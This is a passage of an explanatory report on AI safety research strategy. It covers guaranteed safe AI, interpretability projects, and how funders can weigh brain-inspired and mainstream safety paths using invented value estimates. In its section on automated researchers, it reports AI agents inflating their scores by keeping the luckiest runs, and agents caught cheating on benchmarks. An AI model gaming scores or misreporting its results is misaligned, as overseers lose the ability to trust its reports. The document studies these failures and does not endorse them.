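The verifier can therefore prove that the tank won't overflow, no matter how the controller was designed. If the valve might stick, the verifier can only prove an upper limit on the chance of an overflow. For a valve that closes 50 times a year, with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of sticking each time it closes, that limit is 0.5 per cent a year.

The proof's guarantee holds only if the world model is right. If the pipe can really deliver 12 litres a minute, the level could reach 104 litres and the tank would overflow, even with no mistake in the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the world model to cover every possible effect that matters for the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. The right level of detail depends on the task, and the model does not have to describe the whole world.

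This makes the approach promising for machinery, where engineers know the relevant physics and can define failure exactly. It is much harder to apply to a general assistant. A specification such as "don't manipulate the user" has no agreed mathematical form, and to check it, a world model would have to predict how people respond to what they read. If the model were conservative enough, the verifier would reject almost every useful response, and the safety tax would be mostly lost usefulness rather than computing power.

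Like the interpretability methods, guaranteed safe AI can work with a mainstream model. A neural network could propose a controller for the tank, and the verifier would accept or reject it without any information about how the network produced it. Developers would then need less interpretability, because the safety of the result would depend on the proof.

### Results at a scale that matters

None of the brain-inspired programs produced measurements showing that its approach made a leading AI model more capable or safer. The interpretability projects have come closer to showing this, but their results vary greatly in scale.

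| Project | Largest system studied | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoders | Claude Opus 4.6 | Recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in activations; helped trace a fault to the training data |
| Study of ordinary neurons | Qwen3-32B, with early work on larger models | About 90 per cent have one main job, by a preliminary estimate |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Circuits about 16 times smaller, for 100 to 1,000 times the computing power |
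| Scientist AI | Proposed in 2025 | The proposal rests on arguments and on experiments with existing agents |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Framework set out in 2024 | The framework defines what a guarantee must contain |

Natural language autoencoders have the strongest record because Anthropic tested them on the kind of model people use. They have an advantage over the brain programs largely because they are an add-on. The researchers could start with a leading model and look for faults in it, whereas Blue Brain and the neuromorphic chip designers had to build a new system before they could test whether it was useful.

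Like the neuromorphic chips, the weight-sparse models produce impressive results on small tasks but have a large disadvantage at the size customers want. But Gao and colleagues published a measurement of that disadvantage and did not propose the models as a replacement for mainstream AI. They hope to build readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and use them to learn what to look for in stronger ones. Neuroscientists make a similar case for brain simulators as scientific instruments.

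The OpenAI team also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activity of each into that of the other. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across the bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The team suggests training a bridged sparse model only on examples of one important behaviour, such as deception, which would need far less computing power than explaining everything a leading model does.

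## How should a funder judge a proposed path to safer AI?

The OpenAI team that trained weight-sparse transformers measured both how much its method explains and how much compute it requires. Few applicants for research money can provide both measurements, and most of the brain-inspired programs won their funding before anyone had agreed on what to measure. To avoid repeating this, a funder can ask seven questions before awarding a grant and again at each renewal.

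### Seven questions

| Question | What a useful answer contains | A case from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Which safety property should improve? | One named property and a test for it | "Brain-like" networks differed widely in robustness |
| Has anyone measured it? | A comparison with the best conventional method | The front end modelled on visual cortex far outdid an undefended network, but not adversarial training |
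| How does the effect change with scale? | Results at several sizes | Loihi's energy advantage shrank as networks grew |
| When would it be ready? | The missing data or tools, and how fast they are improving | The Human Brain Project set no date for emulating the brain's abilities |
| Who would adopt it? | A likely user, and what switching would cost that user | NorthPole needed hundreds of chips for a large model |
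| What does it add to dangerous capability? | What a careless developer could do with the results | A learning algorithm copied from the cortex would serve any goal |
| What result would end the funding? | A number and a date, agreed in advance | SyNAPSE had staged targets, but contractors could meet them without making a useful chip |

Mineault and colleagues used a similar process to assess their eight proposals. They described each idea in enough detail to test, judged its effect on safety and capability, checked whether the necessary data and tools existed, and then recommended research. Their steps don't cover adoption or stopping, which matter more to a funder.

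The questions are most useful when a proposal has an attractive but vague aim. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on emerging technologies, invites proposals for brain-inspired AI safety. It suggests, among other directions, neuromorphic systems that perform "specialized cognitive functions like empathy" alongside mainstream AI. Empathy can mean noticing that somebody is upset or caring about it. A con artist may be very good at noticing without caring, so an applicant should propose a test of caring, such as whether the system gives up some of its own reward to spare another agent harm when it has no reason to think anyone is watching.

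### How fast brain data and AI are growing

Whether a brain-based project will be ready in time depends partly on how quickly its tools improve. Mineault and colleagues give doubling times for the number of neurons that scientists can record at once and for the computing power used in AI. The growth over ten years is

2^(10 / doubling time in years)

| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
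|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded with electrodes | 5.2 years | About 4-fold |
| Neurons recorded by imaging | 1.6 years | About 76-fold |
| AI computing power, slower estimate | 10 months | About 4,000-fold |
| AI computing power, faster estimate | 6 months | About a million-fold |

The recording rates come from 151 papers, which Mineault and colleagues found partly by having a language model screen 44,000 abstracts. A later estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues, which counts both the number of neurons and how often each method samples them, falls between the two. They find that the flow of data from neural recordings grew about 100-fold between 2008 and 2025, doubling every 2.6 years, or growing 15-fold in ten years. The cost of mapping a neuron's connections has halved about every five years on average since the first worm connectome in 1986, though probably not steadily.

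The AI computing rates date from 2024, and the faster one is unlikely to last a decade. Suppose that a training run costs $100 million today and that computing becomes 30 times cheaper in ten years (both figures are invented). A run with 4,000 times the computing power would then cost about $13 billion, which a very large company could afford. A run with a million times the computing power would cost more than $3 trillion.

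The AI race shows no sign of slowing, judging by what models can do. METR estimates the longest task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. That is a doubling roughly every four to five months.

Comparisons between brain recording and computing power can mislead. Developers can use scaling laws to predict roughly how much more computing power will improve their models, but no comparable law connects the number of recorded neurons to the safety of an AI system. Recording ten times as many neurons in mice watching the same videos might add almost nothing to knowledge of social behaviour, while a small recording from the right part of the hypothalamus might add a great deal. Faster computers also help neuroscientists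 analyse whatever they record.

A brain-based project therefore needs to get enough of the right data before dangerous AI systems arrive, but its data doesn't have to grow as fast as AI computing. If a project needs ten times as many neurons as today's methods can record, it will wait about 5 years at the imaging rate and 17 years at the electrode rate. Mineault and colleagues think that a well-funded, concerted effort could cut the doubling time for electrodes to two years, which would shorten the 17-year wait to about 7. To check whether a project could get its data in time, a funder needs to know how many neurons it requires, not just that recording technology is improving exponentially.

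### A rough estimate of value

A funder can combine several of the answers into one estimate:

value = chance it works × chance it is ready in time × chance of adoption × safety gain

Each chance is conditional on the earlier conditions being met, so the chance of adoption is the chance that developers would use the method if it worked and arrived in time. The numbers below are invented, and the units of safety gain are arbitrary. The replacement path would bring ten times the safety gain of the add-on path if everything went well.

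| Path | Works | Ready in time | Adopted | Safety gain | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, little time | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 50 | 0.2 |
| Add-on, little time | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 5 | 1.05 |
| Replacement, more time | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50 | 3.0 |
| Add-on, more time | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 5 | 1.6 |

The add-on is worth about five times as much as the replacement when there is little time, but the replacement is worth nearly twice as much as the add-on when there is more.

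The extra time accounts for only part of this reversal. If the replacement's chance of adoption stayed at 0.2, its value would be

0.2 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 50 = 1.2

and the add-on would still be ahead. The replacement wins only if extra time also persuades developers to switch, perhaps because it lets suppliers build suitable chips and software. The history of neuromorphic hardware gives little reason to assume that this will happen by itself.

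The estimate is only as reliable as its least certain number, which for a replacement path is usually the safety gain. Nobody has measured how much safer a capable brain-like AI would be. If an applicant assumes a gain of 50 and the true figure is 5, the replacement's value with more time falls from 3.0 to 0.3. An early grant should therefore pay for work that tests the least certain number, even if another part of the project would make a better demonstration.

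A funder also needs to know what the money would change. Suppose AI companies already pay for most of an add-on project, so a $10 million grant would raise its value only from 1.00 to 1.05. The same grant might allow a neglected replacement project to exist, raising its value from 0 to 0.2. The grant would then do four times as much good in the replacement project, even though the add-on is the better project. This is a good argument for looking at neglected ideas, provided $10 million is enough to give them the assumed chance of success.

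### How much time is there?

Forecasts disagree about the date that matters most, when AI research will be automated. Automation could make AI progress much faster, and Lermen (2026) collects several predictions about it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that AI research would involve no humans by the end of 2028. Both men know their companies' unreleased work, but they also have commercial reasons to sound confident. Lermen also cites interviews with 25 leading AI researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The group disagreed about when it would happen.

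Evidence from late 2026 supports both caution and urgency. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) conclude that AI is still far from automating its own development but that progress has been exceptionally fast. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. If so, funders may get less warning of such automation than they expect.

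With the invented numbers above, a funder should prefer the replacement path only if the chance of having more time is at least a little under 40 per cent. Clark's forecast leaves 40 per cent for all dates after 2028 combined, including 2029, so a funder who accepts it should probably favour the add-on. A funder who expects another 20 years should favour the replacement. Two funders who agree completely about the science can therefore disagree about a grant because they expect different timelines.

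The forecasts are a particular problem for large neuroscience projects. In 2024 Mineault and colleagues listed several that a coordinated effort could complete within seven years, including better electrodes and a simulation of the whole mouse cortex with simple model neurons. A seven-year project begun that year would end in 2031, three years after Pachocki's date, and safety researchers would still have to turn the results into something developers could use.

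A slowdown required by law would change a funder's assessment by giving brain research more time. If governments delayed the most dangerous systems by five years but left brain research alone, then at the earlier rates scientists could record about nine times as many neurons by imaging by the end of the delay, but only twice as many with electrodes. A one-year delay would increase the number recorded by imaging by only about half.

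What such a law requires would matter as much as how long it lasts. A limit on the size of training runs would give a replacement path more time but would not oblige anyone to adopt it, so the path's value might rise only to 1.2. A law that also required developers to show how their systems reach decisions could directly raise the chance of adoption. But a strict limit could stop researchers from testing whether a safer design still works at large scale. A funder who thinks a slowdown is likely should ask applicants how their plans would fare under each kind of rule.

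### When safety work speeds up capability

The value estimate leaves out harm. Differential technology development means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues argue that people can sometimes foresee how technologies will affect risk and sometimes change the order in which they arrive. They suggest that governments and philanthropists take this into account when funding research. According to *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, they considered calling the idea "responsible innovation sequencing", which makes the emphasis on order clearer.

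A project can speed up safety and still do harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without a grant, dangerous AI arrives in year 6 and protection against it in year 8.

| Grant | Protection ready | Dangerous AI arrives | Years without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 8 | Year 6 | 2 |
| A monitoring tool, which speeds up protection by 3 years and AI by 1 | Year 5 | Year 5 | 0 |
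| A brain-derived learning algorithm, which speeds up protection by 2 years and AI by 3 | Year 6 | Year 3 | 3 |

The learning algorithm brings protection two years sooner but leaves the world exposed for longer. A funder can account for this by multiplying the chance that a project speeds up dangerous AI by the harm that would cause, then subtracting the result from the estimate. The subtraction applies even if the project's safety work fails, because other developers can still use the algorithm.

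In practice, it is hard to tell which technologies reduce risk. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers helped to develop, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made models more likely to do what people wanted, but also helped make chatbots good enough to become popular products. A funder judging it as a grant proposal would have struggled to predict which effect would be larger.

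Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, finds the same difficulty in using AI to run alignment experiments. An AI system needs nearly the same skills to run these experiments as to make AI more capable, so companies will probably develop those skills anyway. Cotton-Barratt doesn't consider speeding up that development a priority and puts more weight on deciding what the experiments should measure. A useful rule for funders generally is to pay for the part of safety work that commercial competition is least likely to supply.

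Slowing down risky work is difficult too. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that it may require more coordination than countries and companies can achieve. An extra year before superhuman AI might reduce the total risk by giving alignment researchers more time. But each further year should help less, and a very long delay would leave people exposed to other dangerous technologies.

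Better research might also reduce risk without changing the order of discoveries. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of philanthropic funding for science, distinguishes more science, which may bring a dangerous period sooner, from better science, which may make each year of that period safer, for example by helping defenders more than attackers. The study unexpectedly found that this safety benefit probably made little difference to its numbers. Funders should therefore be wary of assuming that good institutions will cancel out the risks of faster progress.

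### Concentrate on mainstream models or spread the money?

If time is short, a funder has a strong case for spending everything on mainstream models. People already use these models, so a method that works on them can help at once, and researchers can test it on the systems they are worried about. Skilled researchers are also scarce. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. Work on a distant alternative takes people away from those directions.

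One reason to fund a portfolio of research paths is that methods for mainstream models may all fail for the same reason. Suppose a funder supports three such methods, each with a 50 per cent chance of working. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all three fail is 12.5 per cent. But if all three depend on one assumption, such as that researchers can read a model's plans from its activations, they may work or fail together, which would raise that chance to 50 per cent. Weaker arguments for a portfolio are that neural networks were once a neglected alternative, and that established hardware can hold back a good idea.

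Adding an unrelated project with a 20 per cent chance of success lowers the chance of total failure from 12.5 to 10 per cent in the independent case and from 50 to 40 per cent in the shared case, which is four times the improvement. A weak project can therefore be a good addition to a portfolio if it fails for different reasons from the rest. But three brain-inspired projects that all assume the same theory of the cortex would add little variety, even if their hardware differed.

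A small grant can also make a difference in a small field. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the goals of brain emulation, so ten more would be a noticeable addition. The field's size is also a reason not to give it a billion euros at once, since it may not have enough trained people to spend the money well.

On balance, most of the money should go to add-on work while the forecasts include dates as early as 2028. A modest share should go to alternatives that rest on different assumptions, especially where a cheap experiment could show whether they deserve more. The right size for that share depends on the funder's timelines and on what others already fund, so a government planning for several decades could reasonably spend more on alternatives than a foundation that expects a crisis within five years.

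### Stages, stopping rules and reviewers

Staged funding makes risky ideas much cheaper to explore. Suppose a replacement project costs $100 million and has a 20 per cent chance of working. A funder that commits the whole sum to every such project spends an average of $500 million per success.

Suppose instead that a $5 million trial passes every idea that would work but only a quarter of those that wouldn't. The chance of passing is then

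0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4

and the average cost of a project falls to

$5 million + 0.4 × $95 million = $43 million

Each success now costs $215 million. Even if the trial wrongly rejects a fifth of the good ideas, the cost per success rises only to $245 million. These numbers are invented too, but they show that an imperfect early test can be worth running.

Because some advantages grow with scale, as the transformer's did, a trial should compare the proposed method with its best conventional rival at three or four scales. The funder can then continue if the method is behind but catching up, and stop if it is falling further behind.

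Zanichelli and colleagues propose something similar for brain emulation. Results from worms, fish and flies would guide the decision to invest heavily in mammals, while other teams worked on cheaper methods for larger brains. This is a sensible order, but the field still has no standard criteria for judging an emulation. A funder should pay for those criteria first, because otherwise each team will choose a test its own model passes.

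The funder should write down the stopping rule before the first payment, because once a project has staff and a building, its leaders will always be able to name a promising next step. A good rule also assures researchers that they won't lose their funding halfway through a stage because of a change in fashion. Brain experiments often take several years, so a rule requiring results every few months would exclude most neuroscience regardless of merit.

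Reviewers need both expertise and independence, and independence was often missing at the Human Brain Project. A better panel would include a specialist in the proposed method, a specialist in its main rival and someone who would have to adopt the result. None should receive money from the project. The panel should also be able to commission its own tests. For example, ARC Prize's test of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model revealed more about why the model worked than its original scores had.

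### Can AI researchers explore neglected paths cheaply?

Testing an unpopular idea has usually required a team willing to work on it for years. If AI agents could do the work for a few thousand dollars, funders could test dozens of ideas and would have far less need to guess which was best.

Epoch AI's experiment is a discouraging test of this hope. Owen and Bye report that the group gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new method for the later stages of training. It compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. After the researchers allowed for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and seems to have done so by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

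Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest scores. If a useless method's scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will be almost two points above the average. Newer models probably had the human method in their training data but still fell short of its results, so the difficulty was in carrying out ideas as well as having them.

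*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reached a similar result with a different method. Agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' human authors rejected both results.

Agents do much better when they have a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had them work on ten common faults in small language models, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel, reading the literature, proposing training methods and sharing results. Each method was used to train a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the model.

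The scoring made cheating harder. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the improvements. If a method closes 90 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none on the third, its ordinary average is 60 per cent but its geometric mean is zero. The researchers also hid another benchmark from the agents to check whether the improvement was real.

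Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the AI agents' best methods reduced all ten faults, passed the hidden test and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, they closed 85 per cent of the gap, against 20 per cent for human researchers' ideas. The comparison favours the agents, since the 28 human researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues also point out that the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. They excluded the 2.4 per cent of runs in which they caught agents cheating.

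The cost is still remarkably low. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour, not counting GPUs, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960. One proposal that takes a human researcher eight hours to write, at $150 an hour, costs $1,200.

Cheap attempts don't guarantee variety, however. Chen and colleagues' agents tried a range of methods that stayed flat or narrowed slightly as their scores rose. Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* found that independent reruns converged on the same strategies and made the same mistakes. A hundred agents may therefore explore far fewer directions than a hundred people would. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares two advances. An AI-assisted program made a piece of GPU code over 15 per cent faster, largely by executing known strategies better, while Muon, a training method designed by humans,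 cut the training time for a small language model by 21 per cent. A funder looking for neglected paths needs more new ideas like Muon.

Choosing among research paths may be one of the last jobs to hand over to AI. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) include dividing resources between research directions among the tasks that people find hard to check. AI agents that share weights and training data may also share errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Later experiments would expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment people might discover them only after someone had released a dangerous system.

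Automation also helps some paths more than others. Suppose a brain project needs 12 months of animal experiments and 12 months of programming and analysis. If AI agents do the programming and analysis ten times faster, the project still takes 13.2 months. A project that needs 24 months of programming would take 2.4 months. Agents may therefore widen interpretability research's lead over neuroscience, but they will also speed up mainstream AI.

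For now, AI agents are best suited to neglected ideas that can be explored entirely on computers and have a good test. For instance, they could train spiking and ordinary networks at several sizes or write faster software for sparse models. If an idea has no good test, a funder should first pay people to develop one.

### Applying the questions to two proposals

One of the proposals below is to find the brain circuits behind human social instincts and build them into AI, as Steven Byrnes recommends. The other is to continue OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers.

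| Question | Social-instinct circuits | Weight-sparse transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety property | Alignment, through concern for others | Interpretability |
| Measured so far | Some circuits in rodents; no effect on an AI system | Circuits about 16 times smaller on simple tasks |
| Effect of scale | Unknown | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power for the same ability |
| Ready | Probably after 2030 | Small models now; useful links to leading models uncertain |
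| Likely users | Builders of brain-like AI, or of rewards for mainstream models | Safety teams at AI companies |
| Added capability | Low for compassion, higher for drives such as curiosity | Low |
| Result that ends funding | Copied circuits do no better than simple hand-written rewards | Investigators find no more faults than with existing tools |

Neuroscientists have some findings that are useful for the social-instinct project. Mineault and colleagues note that recent brain atlases found that most of the genetic variety in cell types lies below the cortex, in regions that probably supply the brain's rewards. They also report that scientists have collected little data on built-in rewards, but that the data they have from songbirds, flies and rodents have proved very valuable.

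A first grant could pay a small team for two years to turn one well-studied rodent circuit, such as one for parenting, into a reward function for simulated animals. The team should compare this reward with a hand-written one of similar complexity and with a scrambled version of the circuit, testing all three groups of animals in situations they had not met in training. If the copied circuit doesn't produce more reliable care for others than both alternatives, the funding should stop. If it does, the next grant could pay for new recordings from the hypothalamus. Success in simulated mice would still be weak evidence about human morality, so it would justify only the next stage.

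With invented numbers, this project might score 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 50 = 0.15 as the basis for a new kind of AI. As a source of better rewards for mainstream models, it might score 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 20 = 0.24, because a better chance of being ready and finding users would outweigh the smaller safety gain. The funder should therefore ask the team to test its rewards on ordinary learning algorithms from the start. This would also reduce the added danger, because the project would not need to work out how the cortex learns.

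Weight-sparse transformers have better evidence behind them but a narrower use. As a replacement for leading models, the method might score 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.05, because few developers would switch to a model that costs at least 100 times as much to run. The same method might score 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 5 = 0.45 as a tool for studying ordinary models through the "bridges" that OpenAI's team built.

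The next grant should fund a test of the bridges on a larger model. Independent researchers could plant several faults in it, such as a habit of deceiving users in certain circumstances. Two teams with equal budgets would then look for the faults, one using existing tools and the other using those tools plus a bridged sparse model. If the team with the sparse model found no more faults than the other after two rounds, the funder should stop paying for bridges. OpenAI might still continue working on them for other reasons. Outside money is worth less if OpenAI would run the same test anyway.
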